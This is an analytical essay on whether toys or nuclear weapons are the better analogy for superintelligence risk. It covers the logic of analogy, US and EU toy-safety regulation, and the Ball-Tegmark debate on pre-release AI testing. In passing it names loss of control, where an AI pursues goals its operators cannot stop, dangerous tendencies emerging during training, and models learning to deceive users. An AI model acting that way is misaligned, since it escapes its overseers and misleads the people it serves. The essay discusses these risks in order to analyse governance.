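# Superintelligence, children's toys and nuclear weapons: what each comparison of risk shows and where it misleads

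## The two comparisons and how to test an analogy

Superintelligence means artificial intelligence (AI) that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the term with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Researchers do not agree that any existing system qualifies, and some doubt that the idea makes sense. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by a group of forecasters at AI Futures Project, rejects six claims it finds in the work of the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who regard AI as a normal technology. One, in the forecasters' paraphrase, is that superintelligence is "somewhere between meaningless and impossible".

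Superintelligence does not exist, so it has no accident record, and people who argue about its risks reason from hazards they already know. They often compare AI either to consumer goods such as children's toys, which must meet safety standards before they can be sold, or to nuclear weapons. The two comparisons suggest very different amounts of harm and different kinds of control. Toys are controlled through testing and recalls, and nuclear weapons through inspection, treaties and deterrence (a credible threat of unacceptable consequences).

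Most of the evidence in these arguments comes from frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Writers on AI risk distinguish two ways AI could cause harm. In misuse, people use a system to cause harm, for instance to break into the computers that run a power grid. In loss of control, the system pursues goals its operators did not intend, and they cannot stop it. Severity is how much harm a hazard would cause if it occurred, regardless of how likely it is. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

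A definition can assume the likeness that a comparison is supposed to test. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) follows an earlier paper in using "frontier AI" to mean highly capable models that could pose a severe risk to public safety, which already includes part of the likeness to weapons. If the term were defined by capability alone, the danger would have to be established with evidence.

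### The comparisons as people make them

The toy comparison usually appears in disputes over the burden of proof. Sceptics of early regulation point out that inventors have rarely had to prove a new technology safe before developing it, and that governments restricted DDT, asbestos and leaded petrol only after the damage was clear. Supporters of regulation reply that Western countries have for decades required houses, bridges, consumer electronics and children's toys to meet safety rules, and that the companies building AI are best placed to show whether it is safe.

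The toy in this argument stands for any low-risk product that the law still regulates, and a sandwich works as well. *Spies, scientists, defense officials, and tech founders can't agree* (Taylor, 2023) reports a London talk by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook. Russell asked his audience whether they would board an untested aeroplane, then told them, "Even sandwiches are much more regulated than AI systems." He wanted governments across the world to set red lines, including bans on systems that replicate themselves or hack into other people's computers. A system that crossed a line would be taken off the market immediately, and its developer would pay 10% of annual revenue. The withdrawal resembles a product recall, while the worldwide prohibition is closer to arms control. Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology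 and a founder of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, has often made the same comparison. He argues that an American sandwich shop must satisfy a health inspector, while a company that wants to release a far more dangerous AI system faces no comparable check.

The best-known nuclear comparison is a one-sentence statement published in May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco. It says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale ...". The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research underlies modern AI, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. They were ranking priorities, and did not claim that AI would kill the way a bomb does or that an AI catastrophe was as probable as a nuclear war.

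Elon Musk went further in 2014 when, after reading Bostrom's book, he called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. At a conference in Austin in 2018, he dropped the "potentially" and asked why AI had no regulatory oversight. Although he compared AI's danger to that of nuclear weapons, the remedy he implied comes from ordinary industry. No outside regulator licenses a nuclear arsenal before a government deploys it.

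Policy proposals also borrow from the nuclear age, but in opposite directions. Hatz lists a proposal by OpenAI's leaders for a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. She also lists a proposal for a government effort like the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. Someone who shows that AI is like nuclear weapons must therefore still explain whether governments should restrain it or hurry to build it. Hatz notes that the European Union's AI Act and the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, draw on other frameworks, including risk management from product safety law.

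Near the end of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom combines the toy and the bomb by likening humanity to small children playing with a bomb. He uses the image to stress humanity's immaturity. A single sensible child would put the bomb down and fetch an adult, but Bostrom worries that there are many children, each with a trigger within reach, and no adult available.

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who invests in AI companies, dismissed the risk of losing control of AI in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). He argued that AI is a machine, that it has no goals because it is not alive, and that it will no more come to life than a toaster will. This argument assumes that only living things can pursue goals in the sense that matters. A chess program is a counterexample, because it is not alive but still steers towards checkmate whatever its opponent would prefer. The toaster comparison also doesn't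 address misuse, and Andreessen himself conceded that AI will make it easier for criminals and hostile governments to do harm.

### How an analogy supports a conclusion

Philosophers call the familiar case in an analogy the source and the case under study the target. The argument has this form:

- The source has properties P₁, P₂, …, Pₙ, and it also has property Q.
- The target has properties P₁, P₂, …, Pₙ.
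- Therefore the target probably has Q as well.

The form of the argument does not make its conclusion credible. Private companies make both toys and AI models, and children use both, but it does not follow that an AI model is a choking hazard. The argument also needs a reason why the shared properties produce Q in the source, and some grounds for thinking that the same reason applies to the target.

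The British philosopher of science Mary Hesse gave an influential account of analogy in *Models and Analogies in Science* (1963). Her main example is the old comparison of gas molecules with billiard balls. Both move and collide, and Hesse called such known similarities the positive analogy. Known differences, such as billiard balls having colours when molecules do not, make up the negative analogy. The neutral analogy consists of properties of billiard balls that molecules may or may not share, where physicists do not yet know which. Hesse thought the neutral analogy makes a model useful, because it suggests what to investigate next. She also set a condition on arguments from analogy. The properties of the source, the familiar thing in the comparison, must be causally related, and the properties responsible for that relation must not belong to the negative analogy.

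Counting similarities and differences is therefore a poor way to test an analogy. A difference between source and target (a disanalogy) weakens an inference only when it removes something the inference depends on. For example, Hatz finds that several critics object that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, whereas AI is a general-purpose technology with uses across the whole economy. This is a strong point against a proposed ban, because a country loses little economic output by giving up warheads but might lose a great deal by giving up AI. It does almost nothing to weaken the claim that AI could kill as many people as a nuclear war, because a technology's usefulness in hospitals and offices does not limit the worst harm it can do.

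The proposal to control AI through its hardware allows a more detailed use of the test. Weapons programmes need enriched uranium or plutonium, which are scarce and physical, so inspectors can account for them. Training a frontier model takes large amounts of compute (computing hardware and the operations it performs), and the most advanced chips come from a concentrated supply chain. Up to this point, the causal reasoning seems to carry over. But Lennart Heim, Girish Sastry and their co-authors, whose 2024 paper Hatz summarises, point out that chips give off no radiation and are harder to detect. They add that a developer can release a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, after which anyone with a copy can run it. Both differences weaken the inference from a scarce input to a controllable technology, so they matter more than differences in shape, price or chemistry would.

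Russell's sandwich comparison has a different logical form, because it ranks two hazards instead of claiming that they resemble each other. If the law regulates sandwiches, the lesser hazard, it should regulate AI, the greater one, at least as much. Logicians call this an argument *a fortiori*. If the ranking is right, the argument holds despite almost any other difference between sandwiches and AI. Someone who accepts it knows that AI deserves at least some regulation, but not whether testing before sale, which works for toys, would work for AI.

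### The choice of source

The source of an analogy also implies a wider class, and much of the disagreement over AI is about that class. *the technology bucket error*, a 2023 essay, argues that "technology" is too mixed a category to forecast from. A plough, a butterfly hair clip, a computer virus and a nuclear bomb all apply human knowledge but have little else in common, so a good record for technology as a whole predicts nothing about AI. On this view, "weapon" or "alien mind" would describe AI just as accurately and lead to different forecasts.

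One reader of *the technology bucket error* objected that a broad class with many past examples is the only honest evidence about a technology nobody has built yet, and that choosing a narrow class, such as self-replicating bioweapons, assumes the answer. This is a fair objection to anyone who picks nuclear weapons because they are frightening, but it supports using the broad class less than the reader supposed. The dispute is about tail risk, where rare and very large losses account for most of the expected harm, and an average over ploughs and hair clips gives almost no information about those losses.

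History as a whole is an awkward reference class for a different reason. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) reviews the invention of writing, the printing press, the Black Death, nuclear weapons and the internet, and concludes that institutions eventually absorbed every one of these shocks. But only survivors can compile such a list, so it would leave out any change that destroyed the people who went through it. Makrehchi does not rely entirely on the pattern. He expects AI's typical effects to be governable but allows that its rare, extreme effects could be different in kind.

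Makrehchi also uses different analogies for different questions. He takes nuclear technology as the guide to irreversible, global risks, the Industrial Revolution as the guide to work and productivity, and the history of personal computers, the internet and mobile phones as the guide to who gets access and who collects the profits. He adds that the nuclear comparison is about consequences, not physics. This procedure is sounder than asking what AI "is really like", because each comparison then needs to support only the inference it was chosen for.

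### How bad, how likely, how to govern

The public statements quoted above reach three kinds of conclusion. The 2023 signatories were mainly talking about how bad the outcome could be. Andreessen's comparison with a toaster and Bostrom's with children concern how likely that outcome is. Russell and Tegmark draw conclusions about how governments should act. Musk's "more dangerous" combines severity and likelihood, as the word "dangerous" usually does.

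None of these conclusions implies the others. A large asteroid could kill as many people as a nuclear war, but it can't be deterred. Lead paint on toys harms far fewer people, yet governments limit it strictly because laboratories can detect it cheaply and authorities can find the seller. How much effort a hazard deserves depends on its severity, but the means of controlling it depend on other facts, such as whether someone responsible for it would respond to a threat, or whether inspectors could take away an object and test it.

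Analogies help least with estimating likelihood. Safety agencies can count toy injuries each year. No nuclear war has followed the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1945, so estimates of its probability rest on near misses and judgement. There is no record of any kind for superintelligence. A comparison with toys or nuclear weapons may suggest what would have to go wrong, and in what order, but it cannot supply the missing data on how often that would happen.

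### What scholars have made of AI analogies

Matthijs Maas, who works on law and AI governance, collected 55 comparisons in *AI Is Like…* (2023), a review of AI metaphors and their consequences for policy. They include fire, climate change, the human brain, nuclear fission and first contact with aliens. He sorts them by what they describe: what AI is, how it operates, how people relate to it, what it is used for, and what effects it has. The toaster comparison is about what AI is and the bomb comparison is about its effects, which helps to explain why Andreessen and the signatories of 2023 so often fail to address each other's arguments. More broadly, Maas argues that the choice of metaphor has legal consequences. Responsibility tends to fall on the user if AI is called a tool and on the maker if it is called a product. He traces such effects from the first framing of a research field through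 to court decisions, and warns against adopting a metaphor without noticing.

Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, studied only the nuclear comparison. She searched academic databases, preprints and the open web for works that use nuclear history, strategy or institutions to draw lessons for AI governance, and ended with 43. Some are about the 1940s, when scientists knew that a bomb was possible but nobody had built one. Others are about rivalry between states, or treaties and agencies. A newer group covers domestic safety rules, usually with the nuclear power station as the model. "The nuclear analogy" therefore includes comparisons with both weapons and power stations, although a reactor operator, who must show a regulator that risks stay below a set threshold, has more in common with a toy manufacturer than with a general.

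The authors Hatz reviewed compare AI to nuclear technology because both could cause large-scale harm, have civil and military uses, came from scientific breakthroughs, and have strategic value. They concede many differences. AI is software and develops quickly. Private companies lead its development, whereas governments controlled nuclear technology from early on. Compliance is hard to verify, and there is no shared view of the danger like the one that formed after Hiroshima.

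Her main finding is that the analogy can still be useful, because many of these authors do not use it as a template. Some borrow concepts such as deterrence and stability, which nuclear strategists refined over decades, to state exactly where AI departs from them. Others draw warnings from it. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear activities under an international authority. The Soviet Union refused because it saw the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance. One study in the review infers that an AI agreement which locks in one country's lead will not look fair to its rivals. Other authors use the nuclear past to widen the range of options, because governments seriously discussed schemes of international control, put forward by the physicist Niels Bohr and senior American officials, that would ordinarily have sounded naive.

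This is a reasonable defence of the comparison, with two reservations. First, Hatz included only works that discuss a nuclear case and make recommendations about AI, so her sample consists largely of writers who already found the analogy useful. Second, a single historical case is weaker evidence than a repeated pattern. The Baruch Plan failed once, and nobody can rerun 1946 with a fairer plan. Several writers in the review acknowledge this limit in their own evidence. Hatz also observes that the favoured period of nuclear history has shifted from the secrecy and alarm of the 1940s to the later inspections and treaties, and suggests that the apt analogy may change faster than scholars can study it.

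### Whether a metaphor changes what people want

The choice of comparison matters partly because metaphors can influence which policies people support. The psychologists Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky tested this in *Metaphors We Think With* (2011). Participants read a short report on crime in an invented city. It described crime to some readers as a beast preying on the city and to others as a virus infecting it, but the statistics were the same. About three quarters of the "beast" readers proposed enforcement, such as more police or longer sentences, compared with somewhat more than half of the "virus" readers, who were more likely to propose social reform. Very few participants named the metaphor as an influence on their answer.

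Later results were mixed. Gerard Steen, Gudrun Reijnierse and Christian Burgers ran four follow-up experiments, published in 2014, and added a version of the report that contained no metaphor. They found that the metaphor did not affect which policies people preferred. Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied in 2015 that opinion about crime policy had since shifted, and reported that they found the effect again after updating their measures. Because the effect depends so much on how researchers classify the answers, it is probably small.

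Research on AI has addressed the question indirectly. Pranav Khadpe and colleagues (2020) asked people to plan a trip with what they took to be an AI assistant, which had been described to them with metaphors suggesting more or less competence. Those who had expected less judged the assistant more favourably afterwards. The metaphors therefore affected users' opinions of a product, which is different from affecting their views on policy. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) came closer to policy. They had 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain read headlines about catastrophic risks from AI, its present harms or its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe raised concern about catastrophe and did not reduce concern about present harms, which stayed higher. But this study varied the message and used no metaphor, and neither study tested the comparison with toys or with nuclear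 weapons. The idea that comparing AI to a nuclear weapon moves voters towards treaties is therefore a guess, though a natural one.

### Questions to put to any comparison

Six questions pick out the properties on which the inferences about AI depend.

- How bad is the worst case? A comparison of typical outcomes can be accurate and still miss the point, if most of the expected harm lies in the tail.
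- Can anyone reverse the harm, or take back the thing that caused it? Recall assumes that the product can come home. A warhead that has gone off cannot, and neither can model weights once strangers have copied them.
- Do people get to learn from failure? Many safety rules followed accidents that a society could survive. Speed matters here as well as severity: at the event where Russell spoke, Taylor reports, the NATO official David van Weel warned that rules fitted to today's AI would be obsolete in two years.
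- Does the thing act by itself? A doll and a missile both wait for somebody to use them.
- Who holds it? A handful of governments own nuclear weapons and almost any household may own a toy. Bostrom's many children with many triggers are a claim about this question.
- What can an outsider inspect? A laboratory can pull a toy apart, and inspectors can account for uranium. Roeland Decorte, the founder of an AI company, told Taylor that regulators will never have the expertise to know what is inside an individual algorithm. If he is right, they will need something else to examine, such as the hardware or the system's behaviour under test.

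## How toy safety works and what it depends on

A public standard lists hazards that a toy must not have, a laboratory tests samples against it, and the maker certifies that the toy passes. After sale, companies must report serious injuries and may have to recall the toy. In the United States, the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), a federal agency, oversees all these steps. Legislators and officials wrote many of the rules only after children had died. A society can accept learning this way only under certain conditions, which are fairly easy to identify from the history of toys.

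### The standard and its tests

Committees at ASTM International, a private organisation, write the American toy standard, ASTM F963. It was voluntary until the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008 made it compulsory. According to *Toy Safety*, a guide for businesses from the Consumer Product Safety Commission, the standard applies to toys for children under 14, but only toys for children of 12 and under must be tested in a laboratory. It does not cover bicycles, scooters, kites, playground equipment or most art materials. Six editions have had legal force since February 2009, and the current one covers toys made after 20 April 2024.

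The best-known test is for small parts. A technician tries to fit the toy, or any piece that comes off it, into a cylinder 1.25 inches wide with a sloping floor, so that it is 1 inch deep on one side and 2.25 inches deep on the other. The cylinder approximates the throat of a child under three. Anything that fits inside without being compressed is a small part, and toys for children under three may not contain one. The technician checks the toy as sold and again after "use and abuse" tests, which imitate rough play by dropping the toy on a hard floor and by twisting, pulling and squeezing it. Toys with small parts for children from three up to six need only a warning label, according to a CPSC guide reproduced by the retailer Francesca's.

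Other parts of the standard reuse the same cylinder. A loose magnet that fits inside must have a flux index (a measure of magnetic strength) below 50. An expanding material that fits, such as the water-absorbing beads in some toys, must pass completely through a 2-millimetre hole under a set force. Toys for children under eight must have no hazardous points or edges, when new or after the rough handling.

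The chemical rules limit lead in paint to 90 parts per million. They also limit phthalates, which soften plastic, and lead in the material under the paint. For seven other metals, including arsenic, cadmium and mercury, they limit how much may dissolve out of the toy. A laboratory can check nearly all of these requirements with a gauge, a weight or a chemical analysis, and two competent laboratories should get the same result.

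### Testing and certification

Children's products face stricter testing rules in the United States than most other regulated consumer goods, which makers may test in-house and for which CPSC only suggests testing methods. According to *AI-Relevant Regulation*, an online introduction to the agency, one of more than 400 independent laboratories that CPSC has accepted must test a toy before a company sells it. If the company later changes the toy in a way that could affect compliance, it must test the toy or the changed component again. Even an unchanged toy needs new tests every one to three years while it is in production.

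According to CPSC's *FAQs*, the laboratory supplies test results but does not approve the toy. The manufacturer or importer then issues a Children's Product Certificate, which lists the rules the toy meets. A false certificate can bring civil or criminal penalties. For years, companies kept these certificates on file and gave them to the agency only on request. Since 8 July 2026, importers of most regulated products have had to file them electronically with customs, according to CPSC's *Rules Requiring Third-Party Testing and a Children's Product Certificate*.

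Enforcement at the border matters because so many toys are imported. CPSC's *Consumer Safety Alert* (2026) reports that the agency identified 55 shipments of illegal squishy toys at American ports and, with customs officers, kept out 355,683 of the toys. Other illegal toys get through. ConsumerAffairs' *Consumer group finds more ‘Trouble in Toyland’ this holiday season* (2025), which summarises a survey by the consumer group U.S. PIRG Education Fund, reports that CPSC had issued 498 notices of violation for toys through June 2025, 89% of them linked to imports from China, and that counterfeiters avoided the testing system altogether. A legal duty to test is therefore a limited guarantee, because the authorities can enforce it only against sellers they can find.

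### Injury reports and recalls

Once a toy is on sale, the CPSC learns about failures from several sources. Manufacturers, importers, distributors and retailers must report immediately if a product has a defect that could create a substantial risk of injury, if it breaks a safety rule, or if a child has died or suffered serious injury after using it. CPSC staff also estimate national injury totals from the records of a sample of hospital emergency departments. They collect death certificates, and parents can file complaints on a public website.

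A recall usually follows negotiation between the agency and the company. The recall notice identifies the product, its hazard and often the rule it breaks. In one batch of April 2026 recalls, CPSC (2026) listed magnetic stick figures that violated the toy standard and a farm-animal playset that violated the small-parts ban, along with baby loungers, heated socks and dumbbells.

Recalls often come after few known injuries relative to the number of products in circulation. For 2024, PIRG counted 305 recall announcements across all consumer goods, covering more than 83 million products linked to 869 injuries and at least 15 deaths (Axios, *Injuries from recalled products reach 8-year high*, 2025). That is roughly one known injury for every 95,000 products. For toys alone, PIRG counted 110 recalls and 20 government warnings between November 2025 and October 2026, covering more than five million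 toys (ConsumerAffairs, *These popular Christmas toys could put your kids at risk*, 2026). The year before, PIRG's investigators could still buy recalled toys, although selling them is illegal.

### The European system

The European Union relies more on the manufacturer's own checks. Under the Toy Safety Directive of 2009, the maker assesses the toy's hazards, applies the European standards that cover them, signs a declaration and adds the CE mark. An outside body must examine the toy only if the standards do not cover all of its hazards or the maker has not followed them. A European company can therefore legally sell a toy that no independent laboratory has tested. National authorities inspect goods on the market and warn one another through an alert system called Safety Gate.

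A new law, Regulation (EU) 2025/2509, entered into force on 1 January 2026 and will replace the directive from 1 August 2030. Every toy will need a digital product passport that buyers and inspectors can open by scanning a code and customs can check automatically. The existing ban on chemicals that cause cancer, damage genes or harm reproduction will extend to substances that disrupt hormones or sensitise the airways. The regulation also bans the deliberate use of PFAS, a family of very persistent chemicals, and of the most hazardous bisphenols. Makers of digital toys will have to consider risks to children's mental health. European legislators based the chemical bans mainly on toxicology, without waiting for a count of injured children, so even toy rules are not always a response to accidents.

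### How many children toys injure

CPSC estimated that American emergency departments treated 180,900 toy-related injuries among children under 15 in 2024. That is the highest estimate since 2017 and about 8% above the one for 2023. The campaign group World Against Toys Causing Harm (W.A.T.C.H.) cites the 2024 estimate from the agency's annual report in *Injuries and Deaths Associated with Some Summer Hazards & Products* (2026), and also reports 54 toy-related deaths in that age group for 2022 to 2024 combined.

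*Toy-Related Deaths and Injuries Calendar Year 2023* (Bragg, 2024) gives the causes of ten deaths reported to CPSC. The oldest child was six. Two children choked on bouncy balls and two on crayons, two drowned while using flotation toys, and four-year-old twins suffocated in a wooden toy chest. A lorry hit and killed a girl on a scooter, and a ten-month-old died after swallowing a water bead that blocked her intestine.

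Most injuries were far less serious. Emergency departments treated an estimated 231,700 people of all ages for toy-related injuries that year and sent 92% of them home after treatment. Cuts were the most common diagnosis, and unpowered scooters accounted for 23% of the injuries. The rate for children under five was 454 injuries per 100,000, or about one for every 220 children.

The death counts are minimums, and they rise as more death certificates arrive. The total for 2022 went from 11 to 21 between one annual report and the next, partly because staff had begun to include flotation toys. The agency also counts incidents in which a toy was present and may have contributed, and its totals include scooters, which the toy standard does not cover. One of the bouncy balls, an inch across, killed a four-year-old. Shops may sell a ball of that size for four-year-olds if it carries a warning label,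 so some of these deaths would happen even if every company obeyed every rule.

Injury totals show little sign that the 2008 law reduced injuries overall. A PIRG statement carried by Common Dreams (2009) put toy-related emergency visits by children under five at more than 82,000 in 2008. Bragg's estimate for 2023 is 83,800, and she found no statistically significant linear trend between 2016 and 2023. NYPIRG's *Toyland Report 2025* (2025) concedes that most experts think toys have become safer but that the numbers do not show it. One probable reason is that falls from scooters and ordinary cuts dominate the counts, while the law dealt mainly with poisoning and choking. Counts of emergency visits would also miss most of the benefit of less lead, because lead harms children slowly and seldom sends them to hospital.

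### Lawn darts, lead paint and magnets

Lawn darts were heavy, metal-tipped darts thrown underarm at a ring on the grass. From 1970, federal rules kept them out of toy shops and required a warning label, but let adults buy them as a sporting game. Children played with them anyway. Between 1978 and 1986, according to KPQ's *10 “Worst Toys” of 2026* (2026), the darts sent an estimated 6,100 people to emergency rooms, and at least three children died. In April 1987 a dart killed seven-year-old Michelle Snow in California. Her father campaigned for a ban, which took effect in December 1988. Officials had recognised the hazard eighteen years earlier but relied on labels and on where shops displayed the darts. No test could have made the darts safe, because the game depended on the same weight and point that made them dangerous. The ban did not remove the darts people already owned, and CPSC still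 asks anyone who finds an old set to destroy it.

The United States banned toy paint with more than 600 parts per million of lead in 1978, long before the lead-paint recalls of 2007, but nobody had to test a toy before selling it. In 2006 a four-year-old boy in Minneapolis died after swallowing a metal charm made almost entirely of lead, which had come free with a pair of shoes. The following summer one company recalled about 1.5 million wooden Thomas & Friends trains and parts, and Mattel recalled close to a million Fisher-Price toys in the United States alone, because factories in China had used leaded paint. The companies knew of no child made ill by these toys. The 2008 Act, which Congress passed about fourteen months after the first of the recalls, cut the limit for paint to 90 parts per million and required companies to have toys tested by an independent laboratory.

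Congress acted quickly once the recalls made the problem public, but the gap in enforcement had lasted almost thirty years. The new law did not remove leaded toys at once. In 2009 CPSC announced recalls and other actions for lead paint that covered nearly 1.3 million toys and other children's products, and PIRG found a preschool book with paint at 1,900 parts per million. Closer inspection and a stricter limit probably explain some of these finds, so they are weak evidence that toys had become worse.

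High-powered magnets led to the longest dispute. If a child swallows two of them, they can attract each other through the intestinal walls and tear holes in them. A toddler died in 2005 after swallowing magnets that had come out of a construction toy, and ASTM added magnet requirements to the toy standard in 2007. Companies then began selling sets of small magnetic balls to adults as desk toys, which the toy standard did not cover. Children swallowed those too, and CPSC pressed sellers to recall them in 2012 and issued a rule in 2014 that in effect banned the sets.

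A federal appeals court struck the rule down in November 2016, in a case brought by the seller Zen Magnets. The judges held that CPSC had not properly supported its findings about the injuries or about what consumers would lose. Many of the hospital records behind its injury estimate mentioned a magnet without identifying the product, so the sets covered by the rule may not have been involved. CPSC adopted a new rule in 2022, after almost six years without one. By then it estimated that emergency departments had treated about 2,400 magnet ingestions a year from 2017 to 2021, and it knew of seven deaths since 2005, two of them outside the United States. Doctors understood the injury well. The delay had more to do with the hospital records, because a regulator that must justify a ban with injury records needs them to name the product.

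### Conditions for learning from injuries

In all three cases, the full rule came after at least one child had died, and in two, after years of further injuries. People reluctantly accept regulating toys this way because five conditions hold.

1. Each failure is small, visible and traceable to a product. One toy usually harms one child, or two in the case of the twins, and doctors can normally see what happened. American children's products must carry tracking labels that connect them to a maker. Lead met this condition badly, because its effects are slow and a high level in a child's blood does not identify a toy. Regulators made up for that by measuring the paint.

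2. Failures are mostly independent. A design fault can repeat across a whole product line, as the recall of millions of toys demonstrates, but one child's choking does not cause another's. The harm therefore builds up slowly enough for reports to arrive and for someone to act on them.

3. The seller can withdraw the product. It can stop shipments, empty the shelves and tell families to throw the toy away, and a toy in a bin does not make copies of itself. Withdrawal is never complete, as the surviving lawn darts prove. With toys an incomplete recall still helps, because every unit that leaves a home removes its share of the danger.

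4. The regulator outlives every failure. No toy accident has threatened CPSC, the courts or the hospitals that count the injured. When the agency lost the magnet case, it could collect better evidence and try again. Children paid for the delay, but the institutions that had to correct the mistake were still there to do it.

5. A test on a sample predicts how the rest will behave. Toys from the same mould and the same materials break in much the same way, and a toy does not behave differently because a technician is watching it. The prediction fails if a factory changes its paint supplier after the test, which is why the law requires new tests after such changes and at regular intervals.

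Some of these conditions can partly replace others. If nobody can see the harm, as with lead, a good test may reveal the hazard before it injures anyone. If a test misses a hazard, as it may when a child uses a toy in a way nobody foresaw, a recall can limit the damage. Nothing on the list can replace the fourth condition, because someone has to survive the failure to correct the rule.

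## The argument that AI should be tested at least as strictly as toys

Campaigners also make the toy argument with other children's products. When California's governor signed a package of child-safety laws in September 2026, the state legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan complained that designers had made cribs, chairs and car seats safe while nobody had expected the same of technology, according to the Associated Press' *California Governor Signs Laws Aimed at Protecting Kids From Social Media* (2026). In Transformer's *Why pressure on AI child safety could also address frontier risks*, Danny Weiss of Common Sense Media, a group that campaigns on children and media, argued that AI models should have to go through testing, as new car seats do. The same article cites a finding that 78% of people in Britain want safety checks on AI products before children can use them.

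Written out in full, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A company must show that a toy is safe before selling it.
2. An advanced AI system could do far more harm than a toy.
3. The law should demand at least as much proof in advance for a greater hazard as for a lesser one.

Therefore a developer should have to test a frontier model, and show that it is safe, before releasing it.

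### What toy law actually demands

Toy makers only have to check their toys for known hazards, so the claim that they must show their toys are safe is slightly too strong. A toy that satisfies every rule can still kill a child. Under the same standard, developers would have to test frontier models for known hazards, which is less than proving them safe.

A bigger problem is that most of the tests in toy law exist only because children had already died or been injured. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, thinks AI rules should develop in a similar order. In a late 2025 debate with Tegmark, published as The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*, he said that companies first build a technology and people gain experience with it. Courts then deal with the early injuries through liability, industry agrees on standards, and governments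 write those standards into law. He expected this to take a decade or more for general AI models, and conceded that it might finish only after superintelligence exists. He argued that standards written without experience tend to be unrealistic and burdensome.

Tegmark agreed that this order had worked for fire and for cars, where seat belts and speed limits came after many deaths. But he argued that learning from mistakes becomes a bad strategy once a technology is so powerful that even one mistake is too many. For example, no government waits for an accident before banning the sale of hydrogen bombs.

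Tegmark has the better argument about timing. Society can learn from toy injuries because it survives them, but nobody can assume in advance that it would survive the worst AI failures. Ball's objection is stronger on what a test should contain. The small-parts cylinder is a good test because doctors and officials knew how children choke. Legislators who act before any accident need another way to learn what to test for.

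In 2024 Ball opposed SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic risks from AI, because he doubted that the next models would have dangerous abilities in biology or hacking. OpenAI then released o1, a model trained to reason before it answers, which did much better in mathematics, biology and cybersecurity. Ball concluded that the risk had risen, and he supported a narrower successor bill, SB 53. He relied on measured abilities and on a plausible series of steps from a model that can reason about biology to a virus made in a laboratory, without an injury count to go on.

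### Whether AI could do more harm than a toy

Tegmark believes that superintelligence could do more damage than hydrogen bombs. Ball replied that he had seen no persuasive account of how AI would cause human extinction. The toy argument does not depend on settling that dispute, because toys are tested to prevent much smaller harms. Ball himself accepts that AI models might contribute to catastrophic cyberattacks or a pandemic, and that lawsuits are a poor remedy for such events because the damages could exceed the responsible company's assets.

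California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. An incident just above that threshold could kill 54 people, the number of toy-related deaths recorded among American children from 2022 to 2024.

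A sceptic can still object to the word "could", because toys injure children every day, whereas nobody has observed a catastrophe of this kind. The objection is relevant to how much a society should spend on prevention, but it would defeat the premise only if the probability of such a catastrophe were close to zero.

### Whether greater danger calls for more proof

The principle that a greater hazard warrants more proof only works if companies can produce the proof. A laboratory can test a toy for small parts, but no accepted test shows that a frontier model is safe. Ball pointed out that even the American aviation regulator asks manufacturers for positive statements about components, such as the composition of turbine blades, rather than proof that an aeroplane will never crash. Engineers have no comparable list for an AI model.

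Tegmark answered that legislators need only name the harms they will not accept, such as teaching terrorists to make biological weapons, and would not have to define superintelligence. A company could then sell its system only if it persuaded independent experts that the system would not cause those harms.

This could work for biological weapons, because testers can ask a model for dangerous instructions and judge the answers. It is much harder to apply to loss of control. Tegmark says most scientists in the field agree that nobody knows how to control something vastly smarter than people. A rule requiring companies to demonstrate control would therefore ban superintelligence for now. Tegmark wants such a ban, and in October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. As long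 as nobody can demonstrate control of the most capable systems, Tegmark would make companies wait, while Ball would let them build and gather evidence.

General-purpose AI models are also harder to test than toys because they have so many uses. A toy has a purpose and an age range, so a technician can imitate what a two-year-old will do with it, whereas the same model may write software and answer medical questions. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, claim that "there is no such thing as a safe model per se". In their view, safety depends largely on the software around a model, on continuous monitoring and on the developer's own security. For example, a developer might remove dangerous biological data from its most capable model, but the danger could return if that model worked with a weaker one that still had the data. A model also does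 better on many tasks when it has more computing time, so a test that allows little time may understate what it can do.

Testing the complete product, and retesting it after every important change as toy law requires, would partly answer this objection. But a test before sale comes too late for some hazards, because a developer can use a powerful model internally for months before selling it, and dangerous tendencies may appear during training.

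Ball fears that an authority with power over a general-purpose technology would attract lobbying from everyone whose business the technology threatens. They might demand, for instance, that no model be allowed to cause job losses. He also worries that a ban would leave research to one officially approved group with a dangerous monopoly. These are reasons to give a regulator limited powers and a short list of harms to prevent, but not to leave every harm unregulated. Ball himself supported SB 53, which has such a list.

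### Models, uses or companies

Ball and his co-author Ketan Ramakrishnan also question whether the law should target models. SB 1047 would have applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. In September 2024, about two weeks before the governor vetoed the bill, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small version of o1. It almost certainly fell below the threshold, yet it beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics.

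Regulating uses instead also has problems. A Texas bill, HB 1709, would have required risk plans and impact assessments wherever AI materially affected decisions about jobs, loans and similar matters. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a small business might have needed an assessment just to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. It is also hard for users to tell if a model has learned to deceive them.

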